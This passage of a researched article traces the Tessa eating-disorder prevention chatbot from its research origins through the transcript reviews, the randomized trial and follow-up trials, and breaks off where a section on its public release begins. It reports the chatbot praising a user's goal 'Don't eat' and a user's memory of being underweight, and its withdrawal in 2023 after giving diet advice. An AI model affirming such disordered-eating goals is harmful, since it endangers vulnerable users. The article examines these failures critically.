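# The Tessa chatbot: its origins in eating-disorder prevention research

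## Why eating-disorder researchers built a chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot that delivered Body Positive, a short body-image program, by text message and Facebook Messenger. It was meant for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. University researchers in the United States and Sweden developed the program. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, helped pay for it, and X2AI, a mental-health chatbot company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. NEDA later offered Tessa to the public, then withdrew it in May 2023 after it gave diet advice.

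The content of Body Positive comes from Student Bodies, a much older online prevention course that C. Barr Taylor, a psychiatrist at Stanford and later at Palo Alto University, developed and tested with colleagues. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the work of turning the course into a chatbot. Denise Wilfley, also at Washington University, worked on both the Student Bodies trials and the Tessa studies. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, another member of the Tessa team, co-wrote a study of X2AI's earlier chatbot.

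### Prevention for women at risk

The team's case for prevention starts from how few people get treatment. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022), their account of building Tessa, cites a prevalence of about 8% among women in the Western world and a treatment rate below 20% among people who develop a disorder. The treatment rate comes from a study of college students and a review of screening on college campuses, so it probably describes students better than it describes everyone who is ill. Fitzsimmons-Craft said in an interview for WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023) that one reason for the gap is that most mental-health providers receive no training in eating disorders. If most people who fall ill go untreated, it makes sense to try to reduce the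 number who fall ill.

This kind of prevention targets risk factors that precede the illness. The Tessa team chose two: worry about one's weight and shape, and thin-ideal internalization, the degree to which a person has adopted thinness as a personal standard. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which about 23% of college-age women were worried enough about their weight and shape to be at risk. They also cite a meta-analysis in which prevention programs cut new cases by 38% relative to control groups. Most of that evidence came from internet-based studies.

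To find women at risk, the researchers used the Weight Concerns Scale, a five-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and counted 47 or above as high risk. *Reducing Eating Disorder Onset in a Very High Risk Sample* (Taylor, Kass and colleagues, 2016) reports that this cutoff identified 79% of the women who later developed an eating disorder and correctly excluded 67% of those who did not. But only 13% of the women above the cutoff developed a disorder. A program that recruits with this scale therefore mostly serves women who would have stayed well without it, so it should be inexpensive and, more importantly, harmless.

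### Student Bodies and its trials

Student Bodies was an eight-week online course based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that sustain a problem. Participants monitored their own behavior, worked toward eating regular meals and dieting less, and practiced questioning their beliefs about their bodies. They could also post at any hour in a moderated online discussion group. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the first large trial, described the program as effective in earlier small, short-term studies.

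Taylor, Bryson and colleagues report that large trial in *Prevention of eating disorders in at-risk college-age women* (2006). Between November 2000 and October 2003, they recruited 480 college-age women with high weight and shape concerns in San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. They assigned the women to Student Bodies or a control group and followed them for up to three years. Scores on the Weight Concerns Scale fell significantly more in the Student Bodies group, and the difference remained at two years.

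*Using the Internet to Reduce Weight-Shape Concerns* (Eating Disorders Review, 2005) reported interim results. After one year, the average score had dropped from 58.0 to 49.9 with the program and risen from 59.8 to 64.0 without it. Women who took the program still scored above the high-risk line on average.

The result was weaker for the trial's main outcome, the time until a woman developed an eating disorder. Forty-three women developed a full or partial disorder during follow-up, with no significant overall difference between the groups. The researchers found a benefit in two subgroups. Among women with a body mass index of 25 or more, nobody who took the course developed a disorder, compared with 11.9% of similar controls by two years. The other subgroup was women who already vomited, used laxatives or diet pills, or exercised compulsively, at levels too low for a diagnosis. In the Bay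 Area, 14.4% of these women who took the course had a disorder by two years, compared with 30.4% of controls. Based on these subgroups, Taylor and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study in which a program had prevented eating disorders among people at high risk. But the second effect appeared at only one of the two sites, so the evidence for it is tentative.

Taylor's group followed it up with a 2016 trial, for which they expanded the course to ten weeks and renamed it Image and Mood. They recruited 206 women who scored 47 or above and had at least one further risk factor, such as past depression or teasing about their eating. A waitlist control group got the program only after the study ended. Over two years, 24% of the women in the program and 31% of those on the waitlist developed a disorder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program showed a modest benefit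 on a broader questionnaire about eating-disorder attitudes and behavior, but not on the Weight Concerns Scale, where scores fell from 57.0 to 42.9 with the program and from 59.4 to 46.3 on the waitlist.

The program again did better in a subgroup. Among women with the highest shape concerns, 20% of those in the program developed an eating disorder, against 42% of controls, though Taylor and colleagues wrote that another randomized trial would need to confirm this. There was decent evidence, with one exception, that the course the team later used for Tessa reduced worry about weight, but much weaker evidence that it prevented eating disorders.

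### What moderators added and what they cost

The researchers also wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the guided discussion group. In *Internet-based preventive intervention for reducing eating disorder risk* (2014), Kass, Wilfley and colleagues randomly assigned 151 women with high weight and shape concerns to Student Bodies with a guided discussion group (74 women) or without one (77). Concerns fell about half a standard deviation more in the guided version, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. Women in that version also had 67% lower odds of still being in the high-risk range afterward. Binge eating did not differ between the two versions.

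The Tessa team read this as evidence that encouragement from a human moderator improves results. That may well be true, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the moderator from that of the other women in the group, because the unguided participants had neither a moderator nor a group. In an earlier trial with 72 undergraduates, risk fell most among women whose discussion group had no moderator. Guided self-help does perform better in the wider literature, though by a smaller margin. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 12 comparisons and put the advantage over unguided self-help at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

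The moderators were graduate students in clinical psychology, supervised by licensed psychologists or psychiatrists. In the 2016 trial, they e-mailed participants when a new session opened and checked the discussion board for unsafe posts at least once a day. Each week they posted a question and replied to answers. Twice during the ten weeks, they sent each woman personal feedback on her symptom checklists, praising what was going well and pointing her to the parts of the course that addressed her difficulties. Even with this support, only 56% of the women who started the program and stayed in it completed at least half of the sessions.

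All this took 48.8 minutes of a moderator's time per participant, plus about eight minutes of supervision, at a total cost of $26. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues called the program inexpensive and easy to disseminate. But Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, wrote that digital programs with human moderation were unlikely to spread widely. The two statements are easier to reconcile at a larger scale. For 10,000 women, the same arrangement would take more than 8,000 hours of moderators' time and about $260,000, and somebody would have to find, train and supervise the moderators. Nacke, Görlich and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored online eating disorder prevention and health promotion for women*, still describe such programs as rarely making it from controlled studies into practice.

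### From moderator to chatbot

The team turned to what Chan and colleagues call "automated moderation", in which a program does part of the moderator's job. It could reply within seconds, remind users to come back and encourage them, at almost no cost per user. Fitzsimmons-Craft made the same argument to The Hospitalist (2022), adding that a chatbot could break the course into "bite-size pieces of information". The format also suited the audience, since nearly all Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone by 2019. Earlier research had found that chatbot programs were easier to use than browser-based ones and had higher response rates.

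The researchers had few earlier eating-disorder chatbots to learn from. A 2019 review of 41 mental-health chatbots had found only one. Their chatbot replaced the moderator but not the discussion group, which was dropped. Chan and colleagues concede that it would not reproduce the deeper conversations that people had led in the Kass trial.

The team then had to decide where the chatbot's replies would come from. In a rule-based chatbot, people write the replies in advance and the software chooses among them. A generative chatbot composes new replies, having learned from examples of earlier conversations. Chan and colleagues set out the trade-off as follows:

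| | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Investigators write and control every reply | Conversations are predefined and therefore limited |
| Generative | Conversation can be fluid and wide-ranging | Needs large, curated sets of examples and considerable technical expertise |

The team chose prewritten replies, stressing that most researchers lack the resources to build a generative system, whereas authoring tools for rule-based chatbots had become usable without much programming experience. They also listed control over the wording as an advantage, which in hindsight looks like a safety consideration. They called the approach a reasonable first step. If Tessa proved effective, they planned to collect more conversations from a large population and use them to train a chatbot that could converse better. They described the first version as a hybrid because X2AI's platform added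 some automatic language analysis to the rules, for instance to detect suicidal statements.

### Partners, money and dates

X2AI already had a mental-health chatbot, called Tess, which offered coping strategies for problems such as depression and anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* (Dosovitsky, Pineda and colleagues, 2020) describes Tess as a set of modules, each a sequence of standardized messages on one topic. An algorithm chose which module a user received. Between July 2017 and September 2018, 4,967 people used Tess. The evidence for its benefits came from small studies. In one study of 74 college students, those who used Tess had larger reductions in depression and anxiety than a control group.

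Some of the existing material concerned food and weight. One of the 12 depression modules gave eating tips, and users most often started with it. Another small study had used Tess to support adolescents with weight management and prediabetes. X2AI had made this material for other purposes, and it was not part of Body Positive, whose conversations the academic team wrote.

Fitzsimmons-Craft's team created Tessa after receiving funding from NEDA in 2018, WHYY reported, to use technology to narrow the treatment gap. According to The Hospitalist, the money came from NEDA's Feeding Hope Fund, and the Swedish Research Council, the National Institute of Mental Health and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute also funded the trial. NEDA helped to find participants too, through a screening questionnaire on its website that referred some women to the study. Others were recruited through social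 media advertising, Instagram influencers and campus flyers. When the researchers' own screening suggested that a woman already had an eating disorder, they excluded her and told her how to reach NEDA's helpline and its directory of treatment providers.

The earliest user messages the team analyzed date from September 7, 2019. From December 2019 to May 2020, the researchers read the transcripts every month and corrected the chatbot's replies. The randomized trial's results, published online on December 28, 2021, showed a small reduction in weight and shape concerns. The paper on the transcripts followed on January 19, 2022.

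By then NEDA had agreed to put Tessa on its website, and Fitzsimmons-Craft expected it to launch during National Eating Disorders Week, the week of February 21, 2022. She called it "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen" and spoke of reaching tens of thousands of people almost immediately. NEDA planned to offer the chatbot to people whose screening results put them at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder, a group the researchers had excluded from their trial.

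## How Tessa worked and what its transcripts showed

The program NEDA planned to put on its website was a short course with a fixed script. When a user first wrote to Tessa, it asked for a study ID number, then gave an introduction covering the program, privacy and what to do in a crisis. The introduction also warned that nobody was following the conversation in real time and that Tessa would sometimes say things that seemed off.

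### A session, step by step

After the introduction came eight conversations in a set order. Chan and colleagues list the topics:

- challenging the thin ideal
- media literacy
- the "4Cs" (comparisons, conversations, commercials and clothing)
- healthy eating
- critical comments
- exercise
- bingeing
- maintenance, or keeping up what one has learned

The researchers' own script therefore included food and exercise. Each conversation with Tessa took about ten minutes, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a trial of a different chatbot. Tessa started each conversation and encouraged users to do two a week, so they would finish in about a month. The whole course took less than an hour and a half, probably much less time than the eight-week Student Bodies course.

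The team wrote Tessa's messages for a phone screen. A standard text message holds 160 characters, so they aimed for fewer than 80 characters in a short message and no more than 160 in a long one. Tessa sent at most three short messages or one long one in a row. This left little room for explanation, so the team put some material into infographics, which users could save as screenshots. The messages also contained emojis and a lot of encouragement.

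A typical step began with an open question, such as a request to name a small healthy-eating goal to work on before the next conversation. The user typed an answer in their own words, and within seconds Tessa sent a prewritten reply and continued the script. At some steps every user got the same reply, while at others X2AI's software first classified the answer as positive, negative or unsure, a process called valence detection, and Tessa sent the reply written for that category. The algorithm was proprietary, and Chan and colleagues do not report how often it classified answers correctly.

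The software also checked messages for keywords, using functions that X2AI had built for its wider platform. "Unsubscribe" was supposed to stop the reminders. If a user swore, the software asked them to continue respectfully. Phrases that suggested self-harm opened a crisis module, which interrupted the script to ask about suicidal thoughts. Dosovitsky and colleagues describe similar routing in Tess, X2AI's earlier chatbot, which switched users to another module if they mentioned something more urgent. Joerin, Rauws and Ackerman (2019) explain in *Psychological Artificial Intelligence Service, Tess* that Tess could also text a counselor to take over in a crisis. Chan and colleagues mention no such handover for Tessa, which they describe as fully automated.

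### Reading the transcripts

The researchers expected the script to need repairs and looked for faults while people were using it. Tessa received at least one message from each of 2,409 people by May 31, 2020. Of these, 210 had completed the researchers' screening survey, and the other 2,199 came through social media. The team had no demographic data for the sample as a whole, so it is unclear how many users belonged to the group Tessa was meant for, or how many already had an eating disorder.

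These users wrote 52,129 comments, and Tessa sent about 105,000 messages. For the monthly reviews, seven of the authors divided up the transcripts, picked out replies that seemed wrong and brought them to the group. The reviews took at most 60 hours of reading and eight hour-long meetings. Even if the reviewers skipped everything Tessa wrote, they had at most about four seconds for each user comment. At that speed, they would probably notice a conversation stuck in a loop, but they could easily miss something subtler.

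Chan and colleagues group what they found into five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced praise | A user answered "Haha" when Tessa proposed a month without "fat talk", and Tessa replied "Wonderful!" | The team replaced most praise with neutral wording and added replies for negative answers |
| Questions outside the script | A user asked how to follow a suggestion, and Tessa repeated the suggestion | New replies admitted that Tessa had no good answer and led back to the script |
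| Unclear wording | Tessa told users to "think about" something, and some just typed "done" | Prompts now began "please share with me" |
| Missed context | A user planned to "change the subject" when others criticized their bodies, and Tessa took this as a command | The team switched off trigger words that the program did not need |
| Technical faults | A user wrote "STOP" and kept getting messages | The team and X2AI's engineers fixed the most disruptive faults first |

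Apart from the technical faults, most of these problems arose because the researchers had to write each reply without knowing what the user would say. Chan and colleagues concluded that rule-based chatbots work best for simple information and short exchanges, since the number of possible errors grows exponentially as conversations get longer and more complex.

Tessa could not answer some important questions. After a passage about noticing hunger and fullness, one user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, and pointed out that "those aren't the same". Tessa replied with a picture of a hunger scale. The user was right, and the question was important to the program because Student Bodies had encouraged regular meals. A human moderator could have explained how the two pieces of advice fit together. The researchers treated the exchange as a problem of unclear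 wording that more specific prompts would solve.

The repairs also caused new faults. The problem with "STOP" appeared only after the team added a system-wide reminder in mid-January 2020. One user argued with Tessa for another 18 lines before giving up. The researchers could edit the script, but they needed X2AI to fix faults deeper in the software. They recommended that developers keep reading transcripts even after a program is "finalized", because any later change might break something.

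### Praise for "Don't eat"

The researchers wanted Tessa to be warm, so the early version praised almost everything, which became dangerous when a user's answer was a warning sign. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa called it awesome that the user could recognize such a moment and added, "let's keep working on making you feel this good more often". A user who had never felt good about themselves got the same reply.

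The question about a healthy-eating goal had the same flaw. When one user answered "Don't eat", Tessa told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back" for the hard work. The team changed the reply to "Thanks for taking the time to think about this", which suits almost any answer because it does not comment on the goal. But a user who planned to stop eating would still get a thank-you and move on to the next part of the script.

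Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply did not address the problem. They thought software could be trained to recognize such answers if they had many more user responses. Valence detection was not well suited to the task because it sorted answers by tone, whereas "Don't eat" is worrying because of what the user intends to do. A keyword rule like the one for self-harm would have caught this answer, but it would have missed many other phrasings and might have set off false alarms, since people in the program often write about food. Chan and colleagues do not describe adding such a rule.

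### A false alarm

The keyword rule for self-harm caused a false alarm. Tessa had asked a user to recall a conversation with negative body talk and say how they could respond differently next time. The user answered that they would move on and recognize that "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" triggered the crisis module, and Tessa asked whether the user had recently thought about suicide.

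The user said no. Tessa then asked whether they wanted to stop talking, and the user said no again. The conversation repeated itself for another ten lines until the user wrote "I broke the bot", left and did not come back. The user had done the exercise well and was in no danger, but dropped out because of a safety feature.

The team switched off other triggers but kept this one, in case it picked up a real crisis. That seems right, since missing a suicidal user would be far worse than losing a participant to a false alarm. False alarms cannot have been common, because the module went off only nine times in the study. But Chan and colleagues do not report how many of the nine were real emergencies, or whether the module missed any, so the study is little evidence of how well Tessa would have protected someone in crisis.

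### Whether the fixes helped

After March 10, 2020, by which time the team had made many of its changes, the researchers reviewed another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. This is encouraging because the review covered about half of all the comments, but the evidence is weak. The reviewers had no scoring rubric and relied on their own judgment of what counted as a problem. Nobody measured whether two reviewers would have flagged the same replies. Chan and colleagues also give no error rate for the earlier months, and the team was assessing its own changes.

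The study also did not test whether the changes helped users. In the published paper, the researchers say they provide no quantitative data on this because they considered the changes important only for "face validity", meaning that the conversations should look sensible to the people having them. They argue, plausibly but without data, that fewer users might leave in frustration and that a bad experience with a digital program could put people off seeking help.

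However, the team had analyzed changes in recruitment, helpfulness ratings, time spent on the program and body image, according to an abstract of *Challenges in Designing an Eating Disorders Prevention Chatbot* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2021) on the journal's preprint page. They found "no evidence" that fixing bugs and reducing inappropriate conversations were associated with better outcomes for users. The published version omits both the analysis and this finding, though it does state that the researchers do not know whether the changes improved users' experience.

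The missing result should not count heavily against the fixes. The team did not randomly assign users to an older or newer version, and the pandemic began partway through, which could have affected both body image and the time people spent on their phones. Average scores are also poor at detecting the benefit of removing a rare but harmful reply, since the average for 2,409 people will hardly change if Tessa stops praising one user for not eating. Still, the paper would have been more informative if it had included the result.

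### Whether Tessa was rule-based

Chan and colleagues call Tessa rule-based through most of their paper, but a hybrid near the end. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argued that Tessa was "not truly rule-based". They cited the valence algorithm and an inappropriate reply from Tessa as evidence. When a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

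This example does not support Sharp and colleagues' argument, because the reply was a standard line that the researchers had written for everyone who reached that point in the script. To fix the problem, the researchers wrote another reply for negative answers and used valence detection, the AI component, to decide who should get it. Sharp and colleagues made a stronger point when they warned that results from a rule-based chatbot may not carry over to an AI chatbot, or to the same chatbot after an upgrade.

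Tessa used some AI to classify users' messages, but people had written the text of its replies, as they had for the rest of X2AI's platform at the time. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) describes "prescripted statements" that mental-health professionals had reviewed and that the software matched to the user's emotion. Joerin and colleagues say that 800 prewritten interventions allowed more than three million different conversations.

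When the classifier made a mistake, the user got the wrong prewritten reply. Tessa once took "No, sorry" as a yes and congratulated the user on agreeing to post a photo. A generative chatbot can also fail by producing a sentence that nobody has read beforehand. Prewritten replies can still be unsafe, and the researchers themselves had written the lines that praised "Don't eat" and being underweight. But once a reviewer found a bad line, the team could rewrite it for every later user.

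Branley-Bell, Feiner and Prossnegg (2024) note in *Ethical Implications of AI-Powered Chatbots* that Tessa's source code is not public, so the evidence that it worked this way comes mainly from its developers. X2AI employees co-wrote both papers about its platform. The transcripts offer some support for this account, because users who gave very different answers received the same reply word for word, as one would expect from a script.

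The version the researchers studied was rule-based by the usual definition. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, allow a rule-based chatbot to recognize a user's intent and match keywords, as long as it cannot generate content. Sharp now seems to use the term in much the same way. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, call their own chatbot rule-based, although it uses Google software to classify what people type. They also write that Tessa "deviated from its rule-based design" in 2023, which implies that Tessa was designed to be rule-based.

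The version of Tessa in the transcript study did not use a large language model, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. *Private Yet Social* (2024), a study of chatbots in eating-disorder recovery, presents Tessa as an example of a chatbot based on one, although Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) had already reported that Tessa "wasn't built using generative AI technologies". The confusion is understandable because the public version later acquired a generative feature.

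## The randomized trial and what it showed

The transcripts showed where Tessa's replies went wrong. To find out whether the program helped anyone, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 352 women access to Tessa, put the other 348 on a waitlist, and followed both groups for six months.

The women were 21 years old on average, and 84.6% were White, according to The Hospitalist. About 54% were heterosexual and 31% bisexual. The two groups were similar in age, race, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation.

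Participants in a prevention trial should not have the illness when they start. To exclude women who were already ill, the team probably used the same questionnaire as in the transcript study. According to Chan and colleagues, the questionnaire detects about 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of cases of purging disorder, in which people purge without binge eating. Some participants may already have been ill, though random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly across the two groups.

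The trial's main outcomes were weight and shape concerns, measured with the Weight Concerns Scale, and thin-ideal internalization. The secondary outcomes were overall eating-disorder symptoms, depression, anxiety and the onset of an eating disorder. The team registered the trial on OSF Registries, a public site for study plans, under the ID 7zmbv.

The results were mixed:

| Outcome | At three months | At six months |
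|---|---|---|
| Weight and shape concerns | d = -0.20 (p = .03) | d = -0.19 (p = .04) |
| Thin-ideal internalization | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = -0.29 (p = .003) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Odds ratio for remaining free of a clinical disorder | 2.37 (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59) |

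### A small effect on weight and shape concerns

The difference between the groups in standard deviations is called d, and a minus sign means that scores fell more with Tessa. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.20 means that the average Tessa user did better than about 58% of the women on the waitlist, compared with 50% if Tessa had no effect. If the standard deviation was 15 to 20 points, which is only a guess, the difference was three or four points on the 100-point scale.

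This effect is small, as Burton, Finkelstein and Brown (2025) also concluded in *Recent Innovations in Eating Disorder Prevention and Early Intervention*. For comparison, they cite a trial of the Body Project, a peer-led group program, in which groups that met online reduced risk factors by 0.56 to 0.94 standard deviations relative to a waitlist. That trial measured effects after one month, when they may have been near their peak, but the gap is still large. In the Kass trial, the effect of adding a guided discussion group to Student Bodies was more than twice the effect of Tessa relative to no program. The trials involved different women, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the chatbot replaced what the moderator and the group had provided.

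A small effect can still be worthwhile if a program costs almost nothing per user, and this one had barely faded by six months. But the statistical evidence for it is borderline. A common correction for testing two main outcomes would lower the threshold for significance from .05 to .025, and neither p-value would fall below that. The results at three and six months are similar, but they come from the same women, so they don't independently confirm the effect.

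Tessa had no effect on thin-ideal internalization, which is disappointing because its first conversation was about challenging the thin ideal. This also makes it harder to say how the program worked. Perhaps women worried less about their own bodies while admiring thinness as much as before, or perhaps the program was too short to change an ideal they had held for years.

The clearest improvement was in overall eating-disorder symptoms at three months, when the average user did better than about 61% of the waitlist group. By six months the difference was no longer significant. The researchers do not give the size of the six-month difference in the abstract, so the benefit may have disappeared or only shrunk. They describe it as short-term, which seems fair.

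### Whether Tessa prevented eating disorders

Tessa users had about twice the waitlist group's odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder (an odds ratio of 2.13). Odds are the number of women who stay well divided by the number who do not, so doubling the odds does not double the share who stay well. If 80% of the waitlist group stayed well, for example, their odds were 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 2.13 gives 8.52, which would mean that about 89% of Tessa users stayed well.

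These percentages are an illustration, because the abstract has no counts of new cases. The practical benefit depends heavily on the true figure:

| If this share of the waitlist group stayed well | This share of Tessa users would have | New cases avoided per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 9 or 10 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 95% | 98% | 2 or 3 |

In each case, Tessa would have prevented about half of the new disorders. That would be a remarkable result for such a short course, since the meta-analysis of prevention programs found a 38% reduction and Taylor's two large trials of the longer, moderated course found no significant reduction overall. Taylor told The Hospitalist that he was "surprised by the effectiveness" of the chatbot.

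The result also does not fit well with the others. If worry about weight fell only slightly and attachment to the thin ideal did not change, it is unclear why half as many women would fall ill. The program did cover bingeing and healthy eating, so it could have changed behavior more directly. The uncertainty is also large. If 90% of the waitlist group stayed well, the interval at six months would run from about 20% to 70% fewer cases, and the lower end is much easier to believe.

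Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues were careful to write that the program "may" reduce onset. Six months is also a short time to judge prevention, because a program that only delays an illness can appear to prevent it. The earlier trials had followed women for two or three years.

### The women who dropped out

Many of the women dropped out of the trial. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 41 randomized trials of mental-health chatbots and similar programs, counting anyone who did not complete the survey at the end of the program as a dropout. On average, about 22% of the people given a chatbot dropped out. In the Tessa trial more than half did, leaving at most 175 of the 352 women. Only five other trials in the review had dropout rates that high.

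Such losses could make Tessa appear to help even if it didn't. Suppose Tessa had no effect and 20 of every 200 women in both groups developed an eating disorder. If ill and well women on the waitlist were equally likely to answer the survey, 90% of those who answered would be well. If half of the well Tessa users answered (90 of 180) but only a quarter of the ill ones did (5 of 20), about 95% of those who answered would be well. The odds ratio would then be 2.0, close to what the researchers reported.

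There is no evidence that this happened, and the bias could run the other way if women who felt better lost interest in the surveys. But the groups had different reasons to stay. Jabir and colleagues suggest that people on a waitlist may be more motivated to remain in a study, and in the trials they pooled, chatbot users were more likely than controls to drop out. Statistical methods can estimate a woman's missing answers from her earlier ones, but they cannot reliably correct for a change after her last survey.

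In the abstract, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues do not report the dropout rate, how they handled missing data, or how many of the eight conversations women completed. The dropout rate would not show how much women used Tessa, because a woman could finish the program and skip the survey, or answer the survey after barely using the program. If most women stopped after one or two conversations, those who continued might have benefited more than the small average effect suggests. Such early stopping might also mean that few people want to use the program for long.

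Jabir and colleagues list 18 trials whose authors cited no protocol or analysis plan, which makes it hard to tell whether they reported only their favorable results. The Tessa trial is not on that list, and its authors reported several null results prominently.

### What the waitlist could not show

A waitlist does rule out one important explanation for improvement. The researchers chose women with high scores, and unusually high scores tend to fall without any help. In Taylor's 2016 trial, the waitlist group's average on the Weight Concerns Scale fell by 13 points. If the Tessa team had only compared women before and after the program, they might have credited the chatbot with a drop that would have happened anyway.

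But comparing Tessa with a waitlist doesn't show how it compares with other kinds of help. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who directs the Columbia Center for Eating Disorders, raised this criticism in The Hospitalist. She called the study "innovative and creative" but its structure "very preliminary", and expected the researchers to use a more active comparison in a later trial. Attia sat on NEDA's board and its Research Advisory Council, and NEDA had helped fund the trial. If that connection influenced her, it more likely made her generous, so her criticism deserves some weight.

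The missing comparison matters because a chatbot is justified only if it works better than something simpler. The same eight lessons could have been delivered as a web page or a series of ordinary text messages, without the risk of praising someone for not eating. The trial cannot show whether the conversation added anything to the lessons.

The trial also cannot separate the program's effect from that of the women's expectations. The women knew whether they had received Tessa, and they reported their own outcomes. After a month of lessons about worrying less about her weight, a woman may report less worry partly because she knows that this is the point. Women on the waitlist might also put off looking for other help because they expect to get the program later. Both effects would make Tessa look better than it is. Jabir and colleagues recommend comparing chatbots with regular mood questionnaires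 or a version of the same app without the conversation, which would remove much of the problem.

Trials in this field often use weak comparison groups. Burton and colleagues counted eight randomized trials of digital programs to prevent eating disorders between 2021 and 2024. Six compared the program with a waitlist or with people who only filled in questionnaires. The reviewers concluded that no digital program was ready to be a first-line option.

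A trial of another chatbot used a stronger comparison. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested ED ESSI, a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment in Australia. Thirty people had a half-hour session with the chatbot, and 30 others received links to information sheets that covered the same main topics and took about as long to read. Over three months, eating-disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group, with small to moderate effects.

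Because both groups received information, this is better evidence that an interactive format can help, but it is still far from conclusive. The trial was small, and participants knew which version they had. By three months, 93% of the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 70% of the other group, so some of the later improvement may have come from treatment. The participants were also patients, whereas Tessa's were women at risk of eating disorders, so the trial provides little evidence about whether Tessa would have worked better than an information sheet.

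### Whether anyone has repeated the trial

Nobody appears to have repeated the Tessa trial. In their 2026 paper on the chatbot JEM, Sharp and colleagues list Tessa among three eating-disorder or body-image chatbots with evidence of effectiveness from randomized trials, but for Tessa they cite only the 2022 result. That result particularly needs an independent repeat because its p-values were borderline and many participants dropped out.

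Some further evidence comes from a shorter version of Tessa, a single-session "mini-course" for people the researchers reached through social media searches. Sharp and colleagues report that users' body image improved moderately and their motivation to change it improved a little. But that study was not a randomized trial, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to Tessa.

*Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* describes another randomized trial that Fitzsimmons-Craft's team has completed, of a chatbot that encouraged people who had screened positive for an eating disorder to seek treatment. The trial does not provide evidence on whether Body Positive prevents eating disorders.

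### The team's later trials

The closest thing to a repeat is a Washington University trial for adolescents (NCT07094503), in which the researchers are adapting their prevention chatbot for a younger and more diverse group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a plan to enroll 400 teenagers of any gender who are at risk of an eating disorder but do not have one. One of the two groups is again a waitlist, whose members get the program after six months. The other group gets five modules on regular eating and body image to use over three months. The software now comes from Wysa, another mental-health chatbot company, and is still rule-based.

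The main outcome is the score on the Weight Concerns Scale at six months, so the results should be fairly easy to compare with Tessa's. A similar effect would make the original finding more credible, but Attia's objection would apply to it too. The trial began in June 2024, and Tundra Space's *Adolescent Chatbot* gives May 30, 2026 as the planned completion date. According to DecenTrialz's *Testing a Digital Chatbot Program to Prevent Eating Disorders*, the trial was still recruiting as of a July 15, 2026 update, and the upper age limit had risen from 17 to 19.

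The team's other new trial (NCT07218302) is for adults who already have an eating disorder, the group the Tessa researchers screened out. Fitzsimmons-Craft leads the trial under a five-year, $3.7 million grant from the National Institutes of Health. She said in WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* that the chatbot would be rule-based, "not generative AI at this stage", with conversations written by experts.

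The researchers want to learn which parts of such a program help, so they have divided it into four components, which deal with the importance people attach to weight and shape, strict dieting, difficult emotions, and urges to binge. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*, they plan to randomly assign 800 adults with binge-eating or purging disorders to 16 groups, one for each combination of components. One group gets no chatbot, only a referral to services. People with anorexia or a high risk of suicide cannot take part.

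If the groups are equal in size, about 400 people will get the component on strict dieting and 400 will not, with the other three components spread evenly across both halves. This design therefore lets the researchers test each component with all 800 people instead of running four separate trials. The main outcome will be eating-disorder symptoms after six months.

The design is less suited to showing whether the chatbot works better than nothing, since only about 50 people will get no component. According to Syfrah's (2025) copy of the registry entry, last updated in October 2025, the trial was not yet recruiting. It was due to start enrollment in March 2026 and end in July 2029.

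## What the researchers said Tessa was for, and what the public received

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, about two months after the trial results appeared. Over the next 15 months, the researchers kept describing it as a narrow prevention course. Meanwhile, NEDA opened it to people the trial had excluded, and X2AI, by then called Cass, added software the trial had not tested.

### The researchers' statements

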